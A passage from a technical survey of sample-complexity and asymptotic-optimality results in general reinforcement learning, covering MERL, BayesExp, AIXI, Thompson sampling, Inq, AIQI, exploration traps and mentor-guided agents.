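$$\frac{4}{\Delta_k^2}\log\frac{N}{\delta^2}$$

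over the false environments. With ten actions and δ = 0.05, this is about 3 million if every Δₖ is 0.01, but only about 1,900 if every Δₖ is 0.4. BayesExp does not need to know in advance which case it faces.

Using every observation also has a disadvantage. BayesExp may explore to settle a question that has no effect on rewards, which MERL would leave open. (Leike's thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a different agent of the same name, which explores when it expects to gain enough information and can work with countably many environments.)

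### Finite MDPs

The number of environments is a poor measure of difficulty for general MDPs. Suppose an MDP has five states, two actions, known rewards and unknown transition probabilities. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, an error of 0.01 in a probability can shift a value by about 1, so a list of candidate environments has to vary the probabilities in steps of about 1%. There are about 4.6 million ways to divide 100% among five next states in whole percentages. Each of the ten state-action pairs needs its own division, so the list has about 10⁶⁷ members, and the bounds for MERL and BayesExp grow in proportion to that number.

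Lattimore and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is exponential in the number of states for this class, although the true dependence is at most quadratic. Observing transitions from one state rules out every candidate that is wrong about that state, whatever it predicts elsewhere. The learner therefore faces ten separate estimation problems instead of one choice among 10⁶⁷ candidates. Even the logarithm of the number of candidates, about 153 here, grows with the square of the number of states, like the bound for R-MAX. The quadratic dependence requires the agent to observe the state. For MDPs in which it cannot, Lattimore and colleagues cite exponential bounds from 2005 that are essentially impossible to improve.

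Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, give a current rate for MDPs with S states and A actions. They estimate every transition probability by counting and then compute the best policy for the estimated MDP. This finds an ε-optimal policy from a number of samples of order

$$\frac{SA}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^3}\log\frac{SA}{\delta}.$$

With their explicit constants and δ = 0.05, the five-state example needs about 1.1 × 10⁸ samples.

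Zurek and Chen's learner has an easier task than MERL's because it uses a generative model. A generative model lets the learner choose any state and action and returns an independent sample of the next state (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025, *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*). The learner does not have to travel to a state to study it and can never fall into a trap, so it could test the last press of a lock a thousand times without jamming it. The rate counts samples collected before the learner settles on a policy, instead of mistakes made while acting. Zurek and Chen call the sample-complexity of exploration a "related but different setting". If each action leads to at most two possible next states, the 2012 bound for a single unbroken run grows at the same rate, up to logarithmic factors.

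Zurek and Chen prove that a log(SA/δ) factor is necessary when the learner fixes the number of samples for each state and action in advance. For learners that choose their samples as they go, the lower bounds they list contain only log(1/δ), and they report gaps in an earlier proof of the larger factor.

### Structure and restarts

Henaff's algorithm achieves a logarithmic dependence on the number of models when a matrix of model errors has low rank and the agent restarts after every episode. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2025) examines what is possible without such structure. The learner receives a set Π of policies and must find one nearly as good as the best of them in an unknown MDP with A actions and episodes of H steps.

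The simplest method runs every policy about 1/ε² times, so the number of episodes it needs is linear in the number of policies, |Π|. Importance sampling instead chooses all actions at random. Each episode then gives evidence about every policy that would have taken the same actions, and about $A^H\log|\Pi|/\varepsilon^2$ episodes are enough. With two actions, ten steps and a million policies, that is about 14,000/ε² episodes instead of 1,000,000/ε². With 44 steps, however, $A^H$ alone is about 2 × 10¹³, and running every policy takes far fewer episodes.

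A lower bound that Li takes from earlier work shows that this trade-off is unavoidable. For some sets of policies, any learner needs a number of samples of order

$$\frac{\min\{A^H,\ |\Pi|,\ SA\}}{\varepsilon^2},$$

even with a generative model. When episodes are long and states are numerous, the smallest of the three terms is |Π|, so restarts alone do not remove the linear dependence. Li's learner knows less than MERL, which has a complete description of every candidate environment, so this bound does not apply to MERL directly. The four-state class shows that a linear dependence can remain even with that knowledge.

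Additional information can make the dependence on |Π| logarithmic. If the learner can ask an expert for the value of each action, and the expert's policy is in Π, a known algorithm needs a number of samples polynomial in log |Π|, A and H. Li proves that this can fail when the expert's policy is not in Π.

Li also replaces |Π| with a quantity called spanning capacity, which depends on the structure of the policies instead of their number. With a generative model, spanning capacity determines how many samples the learner needs in the worst case. But when the learner can only run whole episodes from the start, for some sets of policies it needs more samples than any polynomial in their spanning capacity.

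Two Alignment Forum posts are about finding a measure suited to more general agents. *Entropic Regret I: Deterministic MDPs* calls bounds that grow with the number of hypotheses too restrictive, and the class of all MDPs on a fixed set of states too coarse, because an intelligent agent should look for simple patterns. *Dimensional regret without resets* describes a regret bound that depends on dimensions from learning theory rather than on the numbers of states and actions.

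### Compact infinite classes

A list of MDPs in steps of 1% has another defect. The true probabilities almost certainly lie between the listed ones, so Theorem 1 does not apply. Lattimore and colleagues solve this by grouping similar environments. They define the distance between two environments as the largest difference in value that any policy can have after any history:

$$d(\nu_1,\nu_2)=\sup_{h,\pi}\left|V^{\pi}_{\nu_1}(h)-V^{\pi}_{\nu_2}(h)\right|.$$

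An ε-cover is a collection of sets of environments, each of radius ε, that together contain the whole class. A class that is compact under this distance has a finite ε-cover for every ε. The proof uses compactness only to obtain a finite cover, so having one at the chosen accuracy is enough.

For example, suppose button A of the two-button machine can have any success probability p from 0 to 1. With γ = 0.9, changing p by δ changes the value of any policy by at most 64δ. The factor exceeds 10 because a policy's later presses may depend on earlier outcomes. In an interval of width 1/32, every p is within 1/64 of the midpoint, so the interval has radius at most 1 in value. When ε = 1, 32 such intervals cover this infinite class.

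The modified MERL keeps its statistics on the sets of the cover. When two environments disagree enough to start an exploration phase, MERL records the result for the sets that contain them. It scores each set by the member whose prediction best fits that set's side of the comparison:

$$X(\overline U)=\inf_{\nu\in\overline U}(1-\gamma)\left(V^{\pi}_{\nu}-R\right),\qquad X(\underline U)=\inf_{\nu\in\underline U}(1-\gamma)\left(R-V^{\pi}_{\nu}\right).$$

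A set that contains the true environment can score no worse than the true environment itself, so it is likely to survive. When a set fails the test, MERL removes all its members at once. By Theorem 6, with probability at least 1 − δ, this agent fails to be 2ε-optimal at fewer than $d(E_{\max}+G_{\max})$ steps. This is the bound of Theorem 1, except that N is the number of sets in the cover.

The distance is stricter than the learning problem requires, because it counts every policy, including bad ones. Suppose two machines have the same buttons, with average rewards of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, but one machine's display is red 90% of the time and the other's is red 10% of the time. Pressing A forever is optimal on both and has value 6. A policy that presses A after red and B otherwise has values that differ by about 1.4, so the machines are at least that far apart. A cover may therefore need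 many sets whose differences don't affect the best policy.

Lattimore and colleagues list the changes to MERL without writing out the proof, and some constants need adjustment. Two members of the same set can differ in value by up to 2ε, but MERL explores whenever a gap exceeds ε/4, so it could keep exploring because of differences within a set that it will never eliminate. A finer cover avoids this and needs only modestly more sets when the class has few parameters. But the five-state MDP has 40 free probabilities, so halving the step size multiplies the number of grid points by about 10¹².

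## All computable environments: no uniform bound, and what is proved instead

The modified MERL needs a finite ε-cover, and some classes have none. In Theorem 7, Lattimore and colleagues state that for some non-compact classes, no agent has a finite sample-complexity bound. Their examples are the class of all environments and the class of all computable environments, for which Hutter designed AIXI.

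A non-compact class can still have a uniform bound, which the theorem does not rule out. Suppose a machine has two buttons. Button A always gives a reward of 1, while button B gives 0 until step 100k and 0.5 afterwards, for some unknown whole number k. With γ = 0.9, any two of these machines differ by about 5 in the value of pressing B forever, so no finite number of sets of radius 1 covers them all. Yet an agent that always presses A makes no mistakes on any of them.

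### Why the two examples have no bound

No policy has a uniform bound on its mistakes over the class of all environments. For any policy, there is an environment that gives a reward of 0 for the action the policy chooses and 1 for any other action. The policy's value in this environment is always 0 and the best possible value is always 1/(1−γ), so every step is a mistake.

If the policy is computable, this environment is too, so no computable policy has a finite bound on the class of computable environments either. But AIXI is incomputable, and the environment built against it lies outside that class, so the second example needs another argument.

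In the switching class from the 2014 paper by Lattimore and Hutter, the better of two actions changes once, in one of N long periods. If the safe action is better at first, the agent has to keep testing the uncertain one, so its mistakes grow at least in proportion to N. The class of computable environments contains such a switching class for every N, so no single number can bound the mistakes in all of them.

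This argument applies to deterministic policies, the only kind in the 2013 paper. An agent that randomizes its actions could test the uncertain action with such a small probability that its expected loss stays below ε. A different class of environments rules out a common bound for randomized agents too. Suppose a machine has two buttons and a secret sequence of n presses. Each of the first n presses earns 1 if it matches the sequence and 0 if it does not, and all later rewards are 0. Averaged over the 2ⁿ possible sequences, any agent matches half of the presses. With γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and a large n, at least one sequence gives the agent a better than one-in-four chance of making more than n/4 mistakes. Every such machine is computable, and n can be arbitrarily large.

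### The "up/down" environments

Lattimore and colleagues (2013) cite earlier negative results for the computable case rather than give their own proof. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) showed that for every deterministic policy there is a computable environment in which the policy never converges to optimal behaviour. This is stronger than the lack of a uniform bound, because for small enough ε the policy makes infinitely many mistakes in that one environment.

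The proof uses two environments with the actions "up" and "down". In the first, up always gives a reward of 1/2 and down always gives 0. The second is identical until some step T. After that, once the agent has chosen down enough times in a row, every later down gives 1, while up still gives 1/2. With γ = 0.9, the agent has to choose down three times in a row, and the third down already earns the reward of 1.

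Suppose the policy makes infinitely many such runs in the first environment. At the start of each run its value is at most about 3.6, while pressing up forever is worth 5, so with ε = 1 it makes infinitely many mistakes. Now suppose it makes only finitely many runs, and let T come after the last one. In the second environment the policy then receives the same rewards as in the first, so it never discovers the hidden reward. Its value is at most 5, while pressing down forever is worth 8.1, so every step from T onwards is a mistake.

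The proof also covers incomputable policies, because a computer needs only the number T, not the policy, to run the second environment.

### Optimal on average

Lattimore and Hutter distinguished two kinds of asymptotic optimality. A policy is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment of the class, the gap between its value and the best value tends to 0, and *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the average of this gap over all steps so far tends to 0. A weakly asymptotically optimal policy may make serious mistakes forever, as long as they become rare enough.

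The up/down environments show that no deterministic policy can achieve the strong goal, and the environment that rewards whatever a policy does not do shows that no computable deterministic policy can achieve even the weak one. Lattimore and Hutter note that this second environment is roughly as complex as the policy, so the result matters most when the world is adversarial or contains other learning agents.

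Under geometric discounting, an incomputable policy can reach the weak goal in all deterministic computable environments. The policy usually takes the best action for the first environment on a list that is consistent with the history. At step n it also begins, with probability 1/n, a burst of random actions that lasts about log n steps. In the first million steps it begins about 14 bursts and spends roughly 100 steps on them, so the reward lost to exploration becomes negligible. But the bursts never stop, and they eventually become longer than any fixed horizon, so one of them will at some point happen to follow the best policy for the true environment. This rules out any false candidate that was reducing the agent's reward.

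The wait for a burst that follows a given action sequence can be very long. With two actions and a horizon of 44 steps, each burst follows that sequence with probability 2⁻⁴⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴. Only about log n bursts begin in the first n steps, so the typical wait, counted in steps, is a number with trillions of digits.

The policy is incomputable because no program can always find the first computable environment that agrees with the history. A computer with a source of random numbers could run the policy for smaller classes that a program can list, such as finite MDPs with deterministic transitions and rational rewards.

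For some ways of discounting, no agent can achieve even the weak goal. Suppose the reward at step k has weight 1/(k(k+1)). At step 1,000, half of the remaining weight lies in the next 1,000 steps, and at step 1,000,000 it lies in the next million. Lattimore and Hutter describe an environment in which the agent finds a hidden reward only by taking the worse action for as many steps as it has already taken. The agent loses too much on average if it keeps doing this, but may miss the reward if it stops.

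### Why AIXI stops exploring

Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable stochastic environments. Lattimore and Hutter report that Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010 by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring. The proof covers every Bayesian agent whose prior weights are fixed in advance.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives a small example of how this happens. Action 0 always gives reward 1/2, while action 1 gives reward 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to action 1 never improving and divides the rest among the possible values of i, giving less to larger values. The discount factor is 0.9.

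At step 0, action 1 already gives the higher reward with probability 1/4. Trying it once has an expected value of 5.875, compared with 5 for always taking action 0, so the agent should explore. But suppose it tries action 1 at step 100 and receives 0. The probability that action 1 never improves is now 102/103. Another trial has an expected value of at most 4.55, so the agent never tries again. If action 1 improves at step 1,000, the agent misses half of the attainable reward from then on.

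Sample-complexity and asymptotic optimality require the agent to perform well in every candidate environment, including those it considers very unlikely. The agent can therefore fail to meet these criteria even when it is right, according to its own weights, to stop exploring.

### Guarantees without a rate

Later agents add exploration to Bayesian learning. Their guarantees hold in the limit and assume that the true environment is in the class. Some of these guarantees use a third goal besides the strong and weak ones, *optimality in mean*, which requires the expected gap to tend to 0.

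| Agent | Environments | Further conditions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy of 2011 | Deterministic, computable | Geometric discounting | Weak |
| BayesExp | Countable stochastic class | Horizon grows more slowly than time | Weak |
| Thompson sampling | Countable stochastic class | None on the horizon | In mean |
| Inq | Stochastic, computable | Geometric or similar discounting | Strong |
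| AIQI | Class for which it can predict its own returns | Geometric or faster discounting | Strong, to within ε |

For countable classes, BayesExp explores whenever the expected information gain exceeds a threshold that falls over time. If the prior has finite entropy, the agent can gain only a finite amount of information, so exploration becomes rare.

Thompson sampling draws an environment at random according to the current weights, follows the best policy for it over one effective horizon, and then draws again. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) proves that this method is optimal in mean, which means that for every ε, the probability of a mistake at step t tends to 0. The paper describes this result as a weaker form of a sample-complexity guarantee, without a rate, and considers concrete rates "likely impossible"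 because the class may be very large and non-compact. The secret sequences show that no common bound exists for the class of all computable environments.

The result does not even imply that the number of mistakes is finite. Leike and colleagues give an example in which Thompson sampling never stops returning to a worthless path, because the path might have become valuable since the last visit. With γ = 0.9, each visit lowers the agent's value by at least 0.45 at some step. Leike and colleagues leave open whether Thompson sampling is also weakly optimal, although Cohen and colleagues later describe it as weakly optimal.

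They also left open whether a random policy could be strongly optimal. In 2019, Cohen, Catt and Hutter introduced Inq, a stochastic agent that is strongly optimal. Inq considers explorations of different lengths and is more likely to begin one if it expects to learn more from it. *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Catt, 2022) reports that an implementation of Inq outperformed other asymptotically optimal agents in small grid worlds. Inq makes finitely many mistakes with probability 1 in every computable environment, but no single bound holds for all these environments.

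All these agents maintain models of the environment. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, February 2026) introduced AIQI, which instead directly predicts its own return over the next H steps for each possible action, using a weighted mixture of predictors. It usually takes the action with the highest predicted return, but with a small fixed probability τ it acts at random. Since the return from a step becomes known only H steps later, AIQI has to learn from delayed results.

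For γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the theorem allows τ up to 0.001 and requires H to be at least 66. AIQI is then ε-optimal from some point onwards with probability 1. The up/down argument does not apply to it because it decides again at every step whether to act at random. A run of downs is therefore always possible but unlikely, and the risk of one barely lowers the agent's value.

The main assumption, called a "grain of truth", is that AIQI's predictors include one that correctly forecasts AIQI's own returns. This is circular, because AIQI's behaviour depends on its predictors. Kim and Lee satisfy the condition with a reflective oracle, a theoretical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle. They also prove that AIQI can fail when it learns from a history that another policy produced. AIXI, by contrast, becomes optimal on such histories if any policy does.

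### AIXI in recent theory

Recent work treats AIXI mainly as an ideal for comparison. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, use it as a theoretical upper limit on machine intelligence. They note that AIXI earns the highest expected reward under its prior, but not the highest reward in every environment. They also write that AIXI stops exploring once it is certain enough, and present this as an implicit solution to the problem of balancing exploration and exploitation. The two-action example shows the limits of that solution, since the agent can be 99% certain and still be wrong.

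Genewein and colleagues list several other limits. AIXI is incomputable, its prior depends on the choice of a universal computer, and average performance over all computable worlds may not be what matters in ours. AIXI also lies outside its own class of environments, so it cannot consider a world that contains another AIXI, just as an agent whose class contains only three-press locks cannot consider a four-press lock.

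In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) trace the problem to a separation between agent and world, in which AIXI predicts its observations but treats its own policy as outside the environment. Their agents also predict their own actions and consider whole "universes" that include themselves. Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles to construct a class that includes all computable universes and still satisfies the grain-of-truth condition. An agent's predictions then converge in a wider range of worlds, but the construction does not provide a finite bound on mistakes.

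### Traps

An agent that has fallen into a trap, like the agent with the jammed lock, counts as optimal under all the criteria above, because they measure its performance only from its present history onward. Lattimore and Hutter pointed this out in 2011 for an agent that deliberately enters a "hell" it cannot escape. The problem seemed unavoidable to them for learning in environments where mistakes can be permanent.

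An agent can lower its sample-complexity by entering a trap. Suppose a million machines are hard to tell apart, and each has a button that jams it for good. An agent that presses this button at once makes only one mistake, while an agent that tries to learn may make millions. Lattimore and colleagues acknowledge that MERL will tend to have poor bounds in such classes, because it does not enter the trap to end its mistakes. They call this "a failure of the sample-complexity optimality criterion rather than MERL". That is a fair defence of MERL's mistake count, but MERL is still not safe, since its exploration can lead it into a trap.

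Cohen and colleagues prove that if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, then with probability 1 any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if, after some time, the agent never again has a recognisable opportunity to bring it about with at least some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or what they call "incapacitated". They prove a slightly weaker version for weakly asymptotically optimal agents.

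The theorem assumes the true environment has no "heaven", meaning that the agent's value does not approach the maximum possible. Suppose the agent has tried some dangerous sequence of actions only n times and never tries it again. Some computable environment has behaved identically so far but would give maximal reward forever after one more attempt. The agent has to make that attempt to be optimal there. The same holds after every further attempt, so the agent must keep trying everything that remains possible. If each attempt has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is about 0.004%.

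One author recalls wondering as a child whether he would fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, so he could never rule out that he was missing something wonderful.

"Incapacitated" is a strong word for some of the cases the theorem covers. Cohen and colleagues note that a chess program that cannot destroy itself has lost nothing, but they argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its capacity before destruction became inaccessible. The theorem also gives no time by which either outcome must occur. It does not cover AIXI, which may stop exploring, and Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable behaviour given their result. AIQI is only ε-optimal, so the theorem as stated does not apply to it. But because AIQI acts at random with a fixed probability, it too keeps trying every short sequence of actions for as long as it can.

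One response is to assume that traps do not exist. Leike and colleagues show that, with suitable discounting, the regret of an agent that is optimal in mean grows more slowly than time, provided that the agent can recover from any mistake. Specifically, if it follows the worst policy until step t and then switches to the best one, it must regain almost all of the lost value as t grows. This condition is very strong under geometric discounting, because the horizon stays the same length and recovery has to become ever faster. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, uses a similar assumption to prove a regret bound for deterministic MDPs in which the agent never restarts. She assumes that, in every candidate environment, no action in any state reduces the long-run reward that the agent can still achieve.

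Another response, proposed by Cohen and colleagues, is an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a human expert. Mentee asks the mentor to act when it expects to learn enough from the result, and otherwise follows the policy it considers best. In the limit, it performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it asks for help tends to 0. In a 10 × 10 grid world with traps, it outperformed both its mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents. However, Mentee may never find a better policy if the mentor's actions do not reveal it, and its safety during exploration depends on the mentor's judgement.

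Kosoy also studied learning from a mentor, in finite MDPs whose states the agent can observe. As Cohen and colleagues describe it, Kosoy's agent takes an action in a state only if it has already seen the mentor take that action there. Its regret is finite if the mentor always has some chance of choosing the best action. The method relies on states that recur, so it does not work in environments that depend on the whole history.
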